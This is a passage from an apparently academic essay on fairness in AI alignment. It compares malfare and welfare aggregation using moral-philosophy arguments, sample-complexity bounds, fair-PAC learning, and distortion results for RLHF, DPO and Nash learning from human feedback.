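The example counts against regret more than against malfare. A malfare function applied to the waits selects Alpha at every exponent, but applied to the regrets it selects Omega at every exponent above about 1.11. Even a mild extra concern for large complaints therefore leads to the result that Voorhoeve finds unacceptable. Setting p = 1 avoids this result, but complaints then no longer play a distinctive role because, as Voorhoeve points out, minimising the sum of losses in moral value is the same as maximising the sum of moral value. The view then becomes prioritarianism again.

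Pairwise comparison creates a further difficulty. Suppose three options give Ann, Bob and Charlize these amounts of moral value:

| Option | Ann | Bob | Charlize |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| VI | 6 | 6.5 | 5 |
| VII | 4.5 | 7 | 7 |

The complaint model selects VI over V, VII over VI, and V over VII. Voorhoeve doesn't consider this cycle irrational, because "V when the alternative is VI" involves different losses from "V when the alternative is VII", so the two are different options if losses matter morally. But the cycle is a practical problem for developers, who often test each new model only against the current one. If they minimise the largest regret in each test, they could replace V with VI, VI with VII, and then VII with V again. Comparing all three at once avoids the cycle and selects VI.

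One could defend complaints by arguing that groups of users differ from the islanders. Voorhoeve assumes that nobody has an entitlement or deserves more than anyone else, and that no option has a special status because it is already in place. Only luck decides who waits where, so it seems reasonable to care about the waits and not about who has them. But a group of users that paid for a service, or reorganised its work around it, may have a claim that another group in the same position lacks. Regret could be a fair measure of such claims, though the loss compared with what the developer promised may be a better one.

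Temkin instead measures a person's complaint by comparison with other people. In Temkin's view, it is unfair when some people fare worse than others without having deserved or chosen it. Cowell and Ebert study three versions of this idea, in which people compare themselves with the best-off person, with everyone who is better off, or with the average. All three depend on gaps between people, and a gap is the same size whether we measure it in utility or in loss. Temkin's theory therefore doesn't favour malfare, even though it is framed in terms of complaints.

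### Can many small harms outweigh a large one?

*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) starts from two common judgements. Many people would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. Many would also save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm.

No power mean fits both judgements. Suppose death has a disutility of 1 and the minor harm 0.01. With p = 2, 10,000 minor harms match one death, and with p = 4, 100 million do. At any finite p, enough minor harms outweigh a death. The egalitarian rule fits the second judgement but not the first, because it favours saving one person from death however many others become bedridden. Welfare functions have the same problem. With p above 0, enough small losses outweigh a death, and with p at or below 0, a single person at zero utility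 outweighs everyone else.

Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, proposes adding up only *relevant* claims, which are those strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. A claim is strong enough if we could sympathise with the person's desire to put it ahead of that competing claim. We can sympathise with someone who wants to avoid paralysis even if another person will die, but not with someone who wants to avoid a headache. Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, classify views of this kind as *limited aggregation*. Such views conflict with continuity, one of the axioms behind power means, because a claim that crosses the threshold of relevance can change the choice abruptly. Philosophers have not settled the matter. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, calls the problem of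 numbers one of the most vexing for individualist theories, and quotes Scanlon as having been under no illusion that he had solved it.

They also disagree about what makes a claim strong. Lange (2016), in *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?*, compares two answers. On the first, a claim's strength depends on how much the person stands to gain and on their absolute level of well-being. On the second, it also depends on how they fare compared with the people whose interests conflict with theirs. The first answer doesn't specify how urgency changes with the level of well-being, and the second adds gaps between people, which are the same whether we count harms or benefits.

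If 1% of users receive dangerous medical advice and 99% find the system slightly too wordy, the wordiness may outweigh the dangerous advice when the exponent is low. Raising the exponent makes this less likely but cannot rule it out, so a developer who thinks that some harms should not be weighed against others at all needs a separate constraint.

### Utility monsters and the power of a small group

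Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism in 1974 with the *utility monster*, a being that gains far more from any resource than others lose by giving it up. Maximising total utility seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster. A fixed limit on how well off a group can be prevents this. Malfare has such a limit, even at p = 1, because a group that has everything it wants has a loss of zero and cannot claim any more. Welfare has the same limit if utility is a constant minus loss, so a utility monster cannot arise there either.

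In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell doubts that well-being can grow without limit, since a normal lifetime is long enough for most of the projects that make a life go well. But Chappell follows Parfit in holding that there is no plausible limit to how bad suffering can be, and imagines a monster that starts out in immense suffering and gains relief from each resource. Chappell does not find it absurd to give this monster spare resources, even all of them. In one example, the monster has a well-being of −220 and nine other people have −200. Each of ten resources can relieve two points of the monster's suffering or one point of someone else's. Minimising malfare, with disutility measured from zero well-being, gives the monster all ten at every exponent.

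If Chappell is right about the limits, this favours malfare. A power-mean welfare function needs a lowest possible utility to serve as zero, and there is none if suffering has no limit. Malfare needs only a best possible state. However, the argument is about suffering over very long lives and gives little reason to prefer malfare for survey ratings, which have both a lowest and a highest value.

Chappell also mentions Theron Pummer's "Priority Monster", a being so badly off that prioritarians might greatly harm everyone else to give it the slightest relief. A small group with a very high loss can have a similar effect in training. Suppose 1% of users reject every answer and the other 99% reject 3% of answers. A new system would lower the small group's rejection rate to 90%. The table shows how far everyone else's rejection rate could rise before malfare exceeded its level under the old system.

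| Malfare exponent | Highest acceptable rejection rate for the other 99% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 5.3% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 10 | 61% |
| Infinity | Just under 100% |

The small group has a good deal of influence but no veto at p = 2, and nearly a veto at p = 10, where most people would consider the trade unreasonable. A veto may still be right if rejection stands for serious harm, such as advice that puts people in hospital, and the others face only inconvenience. But then the two groups' losses should not be on the same scale.

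Welfare functions can give a small group even more power. If a group rejects every answer from one system, Nash welfare favours any other system that gives every group more than zero utility, however little the other groups get. Cousins criticises this as "minority rule". Malfare with a finite exponent always limits how much the other groups must give up.

### Levelling down

Parfit's best-known objection to egalitarianism, the *Levelling Down Objection*, concerns cases where equality increases only because the better-off lose. If inequality is bad in itself, then when some people are blind, it must be in one way better to blind everyone else too, even though this would help nobody. Many people find this implication absurd.

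Malfare with a finite exponent never gives a reason to level down, because it rises whenever one group's loss rises and no other group's falls. Suppose a system gives two equal groups losses of 0.01 and 0.19, and a developer makes the system worse for the first group until both have 0.19. Malfare with p = 2 rises from 0.135 to 0.19. Egalitarian malfare stays at 0.19, so it gives no reason either to level down or to avoid doing so. A developer who requires equal losses could meet the requirement by making this change.

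Power-mean welfare with a finite exponent p also falls when one group loses and nobody gains, unless p is 0 or below and some group has zero utility. In that case, levelling the other groups down doesn't change welfare. This exception gives malfare a small advantage over Nash welfare.

Some egalitarians reply that the benefits to those who gain can always outweigh a loss of equality, so they would never favour levelling down on balance. Parfit (2012) rejects this defence because a moral theory can also be implausible in its account of which facts make an outcome better or worse. By that standard, whether malfare escapes the objection depends on how we describe it, even if the ranking of systems stays the same. If we describe malfare with p = 2 in terms of the average loss and the variance of losses, levelling down improves one component, the variance. If we describe it as a sum of squared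 losses, one for each group, levelling down improves nothing, so only this description avoids Parfit's objection.

### Fair chances and fair outcomes

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem with an example. Suppose two people want something that we cannot divide, and we can either give it to the first person or toss a coin for it. The expected sum of utilities is the same, so Harsanyi must be indifferent, but Diamond considers the coin toss fairer because it gives the second person a chance.

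Intermediate rules can agree with Diamond or with Harsanyi, depending on when one applies them. Suppose two equal groups want different systems, and each has a loss of 0 from its preferred system and 1 from the other. Deploying either system gives malfare of 0.71 at p = 2. If the developer tosses a coin to choose, each group has an expected loss of 0.5, so the malfare of the expected losses is 0.5. But the malfare of the outcome is 0.71 however the coin lands, so expected malfare is also 0.71. Similarly, Nash welfare is 0.5 for the expected utilities and 0 for either outcome. Whether to apply the rule before or after the toss is therefore a separate choice from whether to count harms or benefits.

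The philosopher John Broome defends Harsanyi's framework by describing outcomes more finely. If it matters that someone had a fair chance, then losing after a fair toss is a different outcome from losing without one, and the utilities should reflect the difference. Voorhoeve uses the same idea to answer a case by Frances Kamm, in which we can save either Ann's life or Bob's, and saving Bob also spares Charlize a cold. Kamm would toss a coin so that a mere cold does not decide who lives. Voorhoeve replies that if an equal chance of survival is a real benefit, we should count it among the benefits, and tossing the coin is then the best option. If it is not, we should save Bob and spare Charlize the cold. A developer who accepts Broome's approach would need to know how much users value having had a fair chance, which ratings of individual answers do not show.

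Language models make part of the problem easier because they answer the same kinds of question many times. If a model gives each group's preferred answer half the time, both groups' actual average loss is about 0.5, not just their expected loss. But if a single coin toss decides which model to deploy, each group gets only a chance of having the model it prefers. Similarly, someone who asks about a serious decision in a single conversation gets only a chance of a good answer, and a bad one may do harm that later good answers cannot repair.

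### Is minimising malfare a form of negative utilitarianism?

*Negative utilitarianism* is the view that we should minimise suffering, and that happiness matters less or not at all. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that, under this view, a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly would have a duty to use it, since nobody would be left to suffer. A malfare function also counts only bad things, so it may seem open to the same objection.

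The resemblance between minimising malfare and negative utilitarianism is mostly superficial. Negative utilitarians measure suffering from a neutral state and give no weight to happiness above it. A malfare function normally measures how far each group falls short of being fully served, so a missed benefit counts as a loss. A system that does nothing for anyone therefore has high malfare, whereas the dead population in Smart's example has no suffering. At p = 1, minimising malfare is the same as maximising average utility, which no negative utilitarian would accept. The groups and their weights are also fixed, so a malfare function compares ways of serving the same people and can't be used to judge whether those people should exist.

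Smart's objection applies again if the developer chooses a narrower measure of harm. For example, if disutility is the share of answers that a group finds offensive, a model that refuses every request has zero malfare because it offends nobody with its answers, and no useful model can do better. The developer can fix this by counting unhelpful refusals as losses too.

The objection takes another form when the population can change. Suppose 90% of users have a loss of 0.1 and the other 10% have a loss of 0.9, which gives malfare of 0.3 at p = 2. If the second group stops using the product and the developer surveys only current users, malfare falls to 0.1 although nobody is better served. Average utility would also rise, so the problem affects both framings. The developer can avoid it by defining the population in advance and counting anyone who leaves at the loss they would have with no system.

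### Who counts as a group?

All these arguments concern individuals, but alignment methods usually score groups. Temkin (2001) argues that groups are not the proper objects of moral concern, though there may be political and practical reasons to focus on them. Even if white people are better off than Black people on average, Temkin would favour a transfer from a better-off Black person to a worse-off white person, and would generally oppose a transfer in the other direction.

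Group averages can hide the people who matter most on this view. Suppose two groups make up 60% and 40% of users. Under system P, the larger group has an average loss of 0.20, but this average combines 50% of all users with a loss of 0.05 and 10% with a loss of 0.95. Under system Q, everyone in the larger group has a loss of 0.22. The smaller group's loss is 0.30 under both systems.

| Rule | System P | System Q | Better system |
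|---|---|---|---|
| Malfare with p = 2, two groups | 0.245 | 0.255 | P |
| Malfare with p = 2, subgroups separate | 0.357 | 0.255 | Q |
| Nash welfare, two groups | 0.758 | 0.747 | P |
| Nash welfare, subgroups separate | 0.626 | 0.747 | Q |

Scoring groups by their averages, rather than scoring their members separately, never makes the result look worse under either kind of function, and it leaves the plain average unchanged. With population weights, splitting a group changes the result only if the parts fare differently. Once the badly served 10% in the example counts as a separate group, a small gain for one of its members has 4.75 times as much weight as before in malfare with p = 2, and 16 times as much in Nash welfare. Such a subgroup therefore has a strong interest in being counted separately, whichever framing the developer uses.

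Giving every group equal weight is a common alternative to weighting groups by population. If one group contains 1% of users and another contains 99%, equal weights make each member of the small group count 99 times as much as each member of the large one. This could be appropriate if the groups themselves have claims, as some people believe of nations or language communities. But equal weights are a poor way to help people who are badly served, because a small group gets the extra weight even if it is already very well served. Raising the exponent instead gives priority to groups with high losses.

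Yet malfare with population weights measures total harm in a way that leaves little room for the unfairness of singling people out, which Temkin considers important. If a tyrant humiliates part of the population, we may hope that the victims are few, but also find it more unfair when a few people bear all of the treatment. Temkin finds plausible reasons to judge that, as the share of worse-off people grows, the inequality becomes steadily less bad, steadily worse, or first worse and then less bad. With population weights and a finite exponent, malfare always rises as more people have the higher loss.

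The developer usually decides how to divide users into groups, and tends to use the categories that a survey happened to record, such as gender, ethnicity or political outlook. The averages for these groups can then hide people who are badly served for some other reason, such as an unusual dialect or a rare disability. The developer could instead look for the worst-served 1% of users, whatever they have in common. This removes the need to choose categories in advance, but some of these users may have answered the survey at random, and no change to the system would serve them better.

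## Which framing is easier to optimise with limited information?

A developer must estimate a group's true loss or utility from the responses of some of its members, so every estimate is slightly wrong. An objective is of little use if small errors in these estimates can cause large errors in the result. Malfare functions avoid this problem at every permitted exponent, but welfare functions avoid it at only some, and Nash welfare is the hardest to estimate.

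### How errors in the estimates affect malfare

A function is *Lipschitz continuous* if a small change in its inputs changes its output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. For malfare with p ≥ 1, the multiple is 1. If each group's estimated loss is within ε of the truth, estimated malfare is also within ε of the truth. The reason is that, for these exponents, the power mean of a sum is never more than the sum of the power means. If every loss rises by ε, then

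M_p(s + ε; w) ≤ M_p(s; w) + M_p(ε; w) = M_p(s; w) + ε

Smaller increases raise malfare by less, and the same argument in reverse covers estimates that are too low.

The next step is to ask how many samples make every group's estimate accurate. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, states that the average of m random observations between 0 and r misses the true average by more than ε with a probability of at most 2e^(−2mε²/r²). With g groups, the probability that at least one estimate misses by that much is at most g times as large. Cousins concludes that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error in malfare is at most

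r √( ln(2g/δ) / (2m) )

where m is the number of samples from each group. For two groups with losses between 0 and 1, 877 samples per group are enough for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. The number is the same for every exponent from 1 upwards and for any weights. It also grows slowly with the number of groups, reaching 1,659 per group for 100 groups.

These figures apply to a single system that the developer fixes in advance. A developer who compares many systems needs more data, because the one that does best may have done so only by luck. For a million candidates, 3,640 samples per group are enough to estimate the malfare of all of them to within 0.05. The candidate with the lowest estimate then has a malfare within 0.1 of the best candidate's. Training a model amounts to searching an infinite set of candidates, and the number of samples needed depends on how flexible that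 set is.

A developer can estimate malfare accurately and still be badly wrong about a small group's loss. If the developer misjudges only one group's loss, and that group has weight w, the error in malfare is at most w^(1/p) times the error in that loss. For a group with 1% of users, this factor is 0.01 at p = 1, 0.1 at p = 2 and 0.63 at p = 10. At p = 2, the developer could be wrong about the group's loss by 0.5 and still have malfare right to within 0.05. Taking 877 samples from each group rules out an error this large, but a developer who samples users at random would need about 87,700 users to get 877 from a group of this size.

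### Why Nash welfare can require billions of samples

Cousins uses a coin-tossing example to show how much harder Nash welfare can be to estimate. Suppose that group 1 accepts every answer, so its utility is 1, and that group 2 accepts each answer with probability q, so its utility is q. If the groups have equal weight, Nash welfare is √q, which is 0 when q is 0 and 0.1 when q is 1%. A developer who wants an error below 0.05 has to tell these two cases apart, but can't if group 2 rejects every answer in the sample. When q is 1%, it takes about 300 samples to reduce the chance of this to 5%. Estimating group 2's utility to the same precision takes only 29 samples, because the developer only has to tell an acceptance rate of 0 from one of 10%.

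The developer needs many more samples when group 2 is small. If the group's weight is w, Nash welfare is q^w, and for small ε the number of samples needed is approximately ln(1/δ) / (2ε)^(1/w). The table uses ε = δ = 0.05.

| Weight of group 2 | Acceptance rate at which Nash welfare is 0.1 | Samples needed from group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
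| 0.1 | 1 in 10 billion | About 30 billion |

With a weight of 0.1, the developer has to distinguish a group that accepts one answer in ten billion from a group that accepts none, which takes about 30 billion samples.

The difficulty comes from the unlimited priority that Nash welfare gives to a group as its utility approaches zero. A better statistical method cannot remove it, because Nash welfare itself depends on whether the group has nothing or almost nothing. Someone who believes this difference matters enormously has to accept the difficulty of measuring it.

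The difficulty largely disappears if the developer knows that no group's utility is close to zero. When every utility is between 0.1 and 1, an error of ε in each changes Nash welfare by at most 1.86ε, whatever the weights. With two groups, about 3,000 samples from each are then enough. The statistical case against Nash welfare is therefore weak for a product that serves every group tolerably well.

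### Which welfare functions are easy to estimate?

In the 2023 revision, Cousins finds that other welfare functions are much easier to estimate than Nash welfare. Those with p < 0 are Lipschitz continuous, so an error of ε in each utility changes welfare by at most w^(−1/|p|) · ε, where w is the smallest group's weight. Those with p between 0 and 1 satisfy a weaker condition, *Hölder continuity*, which limits the change in welfare to a multiple of a power of the error. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, this change is at most ε^p / p.

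The next table shows these limits for two groups, where the smaller group has a weight of 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05 as before.

| Function | Samples per group |
|---|---|
| Malfare, any p ≥ 1 | 877 are enough |
| Average utility (p = 1) | 877 are enough |
| Welfare, p = 1/2 | 5.6 million are enough |
| Nash welfare (p = 0) | About 30 billion are necessary in the worst case |
| Welfare, p = −1 | About 88,000 are enough |
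| Welfare, p = −10 | About 1,400 are enough |
| Lowest utility | 877 are enough |

The figures for p = 1/2, −1 and −10 cover the worst case, and many populations would need fewer samples. Welfare is easy to estimate at both ends of its range of exponents and hard in the middle. Cousins concludes that welfare is only polynomially harder to optimise than malfare if the exponent stays a fixed distance from zero and no group's weight is negligible, meaning the necessary sample grows no faster than some fixed power of quantities such as 1/ε and the number of groups. The sample can grow exponentially as the exponent approaches zero or as the smallest group's weight shrinks.

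A simulation by Cousins shows that noise can greatly distort estimates of Nash welfare when one group's utility is near zero. A majority with two-thirds of the population has a utility of 0.999, the minority has 0.001, and the developer observes 100 noisy measurements of each. True Nash welfare is 0.10. The noise gives the minority's estimated utility a standard error of 0.029, far larger than the utility itself. If the estimate is one standard error too high, Nash welfare appears to be 0.31. If it is one standard error too low, the estimate is negative, and counting it as zero makes Nash welfare zero. By contrast, if loss is 1 minus utility, lowering the minority's estimated loss by one standard error changes malfare with p = 2 only from 0.58 to 0.56.

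Errors of this size matter in training because the developer chooses the model with the highest estimated welfare. That model's estimate may be highest because the model happened to suit the few members of a disadvantaged group who were in the sample. Cousins warns that it can then serve the rest of the group badly.

Developers can sometimes avoid collecting the worst-case number of samples by starting with a small sample, doubling it repeatedly and stopping when the estimates are accurate enough. Each check could mislead them by chance, so they must divide the permitted failure probability among the checks. Cousins shows that this adds little to the number of samples needed.

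### Fair-PAC learning

Leslie Valiant introduced *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning in 1984 as a way to study whether an algorithm can find a nearly optimal model, with high probability, from a limited sample. Cousins extends the idea to several groups and calls the result *fair-PAC learning*. A set of models is fair-PAC learnable if some algorithm finds, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model whose malfare is within ε of the lowest in the set. The sample size may depend on ε, δ, the number of groups and the complexity of the models, but not on the weights, the exponent or how the groups' data are distributed.

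Cousins proves that for many tasks, including classification into a fixed number of categories, any set of models that is PAC learnable for one group is also fair-PAC learnable for several groups. It is not known whether this is true for every loss. No equally general result is possible for welfare, since the coin example shows that no single sample size works for every weight and exponent. The 2023 definition therefore lets the sample size depend on the welfare function.

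Learning is easiest when one model could serve every group perfectly. The developer can then combine equal samples from all g groups and train until the average loss is below ε/g. No group's loss can exceed g times the average, so malfare is below ε at every exponent.

This shortcut fails when groups want different things. Suppose one group always wants blunt answers and the other always wants gentle ones. The egalitarian rule favours giving each kind of answer half the time. But a developer who minimises a weighted average of the two losses gets only blunt answers if the first group has more weight, and only gentle answers if the second does. If the weights are equal, every mixture has the same average loss, so minimising that average doesn't favour the even split. Cousins uses a similar example to show that reweighting the groups and applying an ordinary learning algorithm is not enough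 in general.

Computing time matters too. Malfare is a convex function of the groups' losses. In models such as logistic regression, the losses are convex functions of the model's parameters, so malfare is as well, and any local minimum is also a global one. Cousins gives an algorithm that gets within ε of the minimum in polynomial time by taking repeated steps downhill. Welfare is a concave function of utilities, so maximising it is no harder in this respect. However, the algorithm's polynomial-time guarantee requires the objective to have a bounded slope, and the slope of Nash welfare has no bound near zero utility. Malfare with a very high exponent has a milder problem, since training may swing back and forth between groups with nearly equal losses. Large language models don't satisfy the convexity condition, so these guarantees don't apply to them directly.

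### Overfitting to small groups

A developer who minimises malfare may still not have enough data. In the census income experiment from the first section, Cousins used linear classifiers and 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, setting aside 10% of the records for testing.

| Group | Share of records | Share earning over $50,000 | Training loss as the exponent rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 85.4% | 25.4% | Generally rose |
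| Black | 9.6% | 12.1% | Fell, mostly at low exponents |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 3.1% | 26.9% | Generally rose |
| Native American | 1.0% | 11.7% | Fell sharply at higher exponents |
| Other | 0.8% | 12.3% | Generally fell |

Which groups gained depended partly on how Cousins measured loss. The main experiment divided each group's loss by the share of its members with high incomes, which multiplied the Black group's loss by 8.3 and the White group's by 3.9. Without this adjustment, the White and Asian groups had higher losses, and raising the exponent helped them instead. One reason is that predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000 is wrong for 25% of White people but only 12% of Black people.

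Test results for the badly served groups generally improved too, but the gap between training and test results widened at higher exponents. Raising the exponent gives a few hundred people more influence over the model, and it starts to fit their peculiarities. Cousins calls this "overfitting to fairness". In a variant using logistic regression, test results improved for the Black and Native American groups but not for the smallest group, "other".

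The two smallest groups each had roughly 400 training records, fewer than the 877 that would guarantee an accurate estimate even for a single fixed model and only two groups. The smaller test set included about 47 Native Americans if the split kept the groups' proportions, so the improvement for that group is uncertain.

A developer might respond by training a separate model for each group, but this can make overfitting worse. Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *To Pool or Not To Pool*, explain that a shared model has less freedom to fit the noise in a small group's data because it must also fit the other groups' data. They measure this freedom by how closely the best available model could match random labels. In an example with groups of 6,500, 3,000 and 500 people, counting only the models that joint training might plausibly select lowered this measure from 0.183 to 0.135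 for the smallest group and from 0.075 to 0.046 for the middle one, but hardly changed it for the largest.

Cousins and colleagues then compared shared and separate models on artificial data from three groups, which made up 75%, 20% and 5% of the sample. For the two smaller groups, the shared models almost always had lower test losses than models trained on each group alone. The exception was in the largest sample, where the smallest group had about 1,640 examples and its own model did better.

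The three groups differed only in how strongly the same features predicted their labels, which favours a shared model. If groups want opposite things, separate models keep improving as the developer collects more data, but a shared model can only be a compromise. A separate model is therefore easier to justify for a small group with unusual preferences than for one with typical preferences, but the group also needs enough data to train it well.

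The study also suggests that raising the exponent makes the model depend more on the small group's limited data, but helps training rule out more of the models that serve some group badly. The theoretical limits on overfitting tightened more under the egalitarian rule than under the utilitarian one, by up to a factor of ten for the largest group.

### How much do comparisons leave out?

In the cases so far, the developer could observe losses or utilities directly, for example by recording whether people accept an answer. RLHF usually relies on comparisons instead. As explained earlier, even unlimited anonymous comparisons may not show which answer has the highest average utility.

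*Distortion* measures how much average utility a method can lose by working with limited information. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the system the method selects. A distortion of 1 means the method always selects a system with the best achievable average utility.

Suppose half of users prefer answer y, half prefer z, and a voting rule breaks the tie in favour of y. Supporters of y may be almost indifferent, with a utility of about 0.5 for either answer, while supporters of z have a utility of 0 for y and 1 for z. Average utility is then 0.25 for y and 0.75 for z, so the distortion is 3. If loss is 1 minus utility, the average loss is 0.75 for y and 0.25 for z, and the ratio is again 3.

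With more answers, costs appear to have a large advantage. The classic results for utilities assume that people report rankings and that everyone's utilities are on a common scale, for example with each person's adding up to 1. With m answers, distortion then grows at least in proportion to √m, even for rules that choose at random. For costs, Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved in 2020 that a voting rule without randomness can guarantee a distortion of at most 3 for any number of answers, the best possible for such rules.

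Much of this gap comes from an extra assumption. The constant of 3 applies to *metric* costs, which treat users and answers as points in space and define a user's cost as the distance to the chosen answer. A user close to one answer then cannot be far from a neighbouring answer, so rankings give more information about costs. Without this assumption, the guarantee for costs can be even worse than for utilities. The supporters of y might have almost no cost under either answer, while the supporters of z have a cost of 1 under y and none under z. Choosing y then gives an average cost of 0.5 when almost zero was possible, so the ratio between the two has no upper limit.

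Assuming a metric may be reasonable if answers differ mainly in their political position, but it is much less plausible if a few users have a medical need that nobody else shares. So the constant of 3 is not a general reason to count harms instead of benefits.

### RLHF and Nash learning

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply distortion to the noisy comparisons that alignment methods use. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. Let k be the inverse of the noise parameter s from the earlier section, so that a higher k means more consistent choices. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

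D = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

| k | Chance of choosing the better answer when it leads by 0.2 | Chance when it leads by 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 73% | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 88% | More than 99.9% | 5.00 |

More consistent choices make the problem worse because the noise in people's choices reveals how strongly they feel. Someone who is nearly indifferent chooses almost at random, while someone with a strong preference rarely picks the answer they like less. If everyone always chose the answer they preferred, weak and strong preferences would look the same.

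Suppose 60% of users have utilities of 0.1 for y and 0 for z, and the other 40% have 0 for y and 0.9 for z. Average utility is 0.06 for y and 0.36 for z. At k = 5, z wins 62% of comparisons, so a developer who follows the majority chooses correctly. At k = 50, y wins 60% of comparisons, so the developer chooses y, which has one-sixth of z's average utility.

How much information is lost depends on how the question is asked. Gölz and colleagues cite an older observation that if people vote for an answer with a probability equal to their utility for it, the share of votes is an unbiased estimate of average utility. Comparisons lack this property because the probability of choosing an answer follows an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line.

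The paper compares standard RLHF with *Nash learning from human feedback*, which looks for a policy (a probability for each response) that no other available policy beats on average in comparisons. This method is unrelated to Nash welfare, though both are named after John Nash. The paper also analyses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. In this setting, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

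| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift from the original model | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about k, and at most a multiple of k² | At least exponential in k |
| Nash learning | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| Lowest any method can guarantee | About k/2 | About k/2 |

The approximations hold for large k. With a limit on drift, the distortion of RLHF can be unbounded if the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently. Nash learning's guarantee holds for any method of selecting the pairs and any limit on drift.

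The proof for Nash learning is short. Define the margin of one response over another as its probability of winning minus its probability of losing. For a user with utility u for the first response and v for the second, Gölz and colleagues show that the S-shaped curve always lies below a linear function of the two utilities:

margin ≤ (k/2)(u − v/D)

The Nash policy has average utility W, and the best available policy has average utility W*. No policy beats the Nash policy on average, so its average margin against the best policy is at least zero. Averaging the inequality over users and responses gives 0 ≤ W − W*/D, so W ≥ W*/D. RLHF lacks this guarantee because it fits a single reward, which may not describe any actual user, and then maximises it.

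The same concern applies to leaderboards that rank language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to comparisons from many kinds of users. These leaderboards effectively use the Borda count, so the top-ranked language model may not have the highest average utility.

These results describe the worst case and assume that k is the same for everyone. They also concern only average utility, so a method with low distortion may still serve a small group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list at once, including groups that overlap, by letting the policy depend on a user's group membership. With enough data, each group's distortion is at most D relative to the best single policy for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows logarithmically with the number of groups and in inverse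 proportion to the smallest group's share of users. If the smallest group has 1% of users, the method therefore needs ten times as many comparisons in total as it would if that group had 10%.

Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with their method, compared with 1.28 with Nash learning.

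### When a good ratio hides a doubled loss

Distortion is a ratio, and a ratio of utilities can be very different from a ratio of losses. Suppose the best available system has an average utility of 0.99 and the selected system has 0.98. The distortion is about 1.01, which seems nearly perfect, but the selected system's average loss is 0.02, twice the best system's 0.01. If loss is the share of answers that people reject, people reject twice as many of the selected system's answers. The reverse happens when utilities are low. Utilities of 0.02 and 0.01 give a distortion of 2, although the losses of 0.98 and 0.99 are almost equal.

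The two systems in each pair differ by 0.01 in both framings, so a limit on the difference, of the kind Hoeffding's inequality gives, avoids the problem. A developer who reports a ratio should say whether it compares utilities or losses, even when using the plain average, for which both framings always select the same system.

Brodkey and colleagues also bound the increase in loss for any policy that no other available policy beats on average, including the one that Nash learning seeks. They measure each person's shortfall, which is how far their utility falls below what their favourite response would give them. With unlimited data, the policy's average shortfall is at most D times that of the best available policy. If loss is 1 minus utility, the same limit applies to average loss, because the loss that would remain if everyone got their favourite response is the same under both policies.

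When k = 5, D is 2.53. If the best policy has an average utility of 0.99, the limit on the utility ratio alone would allow the selected policy's utility to fall to 0.39, a loss of 0.61, which is 61 times the lowest achievable loss. The limit on losses keeps utility above 0.97. When the best average utility is below about 0.72, the limit on the utility ratio gives the stronger guarantee.

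## How do alignment methods protect badly served groups?

Standard RLHF has no step that checks whether any group is badly served. Researchers have proposed several methods that do check, and most focus only on the worst-served group. The methods differ in whether they count benefits or harms, where they set the zero point for measuring them, and how much a developer must know about who belongs to which group.

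### How a minority loses under ordinary RLHF

Halpern and colleagues prove the link between RLHF and the Borda count for an idealised case. The developer knows exactly what share of people prefers each response to each other response, and the reward model can give every response any score. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means adjusting the rewards until the following holds for every response y, where z is drawn at random from the pool of responses that people compare:

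average of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = average of P(y preferred to z)

The right side is the Borda score of y. The left side rises with r(y), and every response is compared against the same pool, so a response with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO, which skips the reward model, also follows the Borda count.

Suppose 60% of users rank a blunt answer first, a balanced one second and a gentle one last. The other 40% rank the balanced answer first, the gentle one second and the blunt one last. The table gives the Borda scores for two comparison pools. A comparison between two versions of the same answer counts as a tie.

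| Comparison pool | Blunt | Balanced | Gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version of each answer | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Four versions of the blunt answer, one of each other answer | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

In the first pool, the balanced answer wins, and nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, although critics complain that this rewards blandness. In the second pool, the blunt answer wins even though nobody has changed their mind, and 40% of users get their last choice. The balanced answer outscores the blunt one only in comparisons with the gentle answer, and the gentle answer is now a smaller part of the pool. This problem is realistic because language models often produce the same answer in many wordings.

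If the developer replaces each split of opinion with the majority's choice before fitting, the blunt answer ranks first in both pools because it beats each of the others by 60 to 40. The scores also don't measure how much people care. *The Sign Estimator* shows that the standard way of pooling comparisons can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

### Maximising the lowest reward

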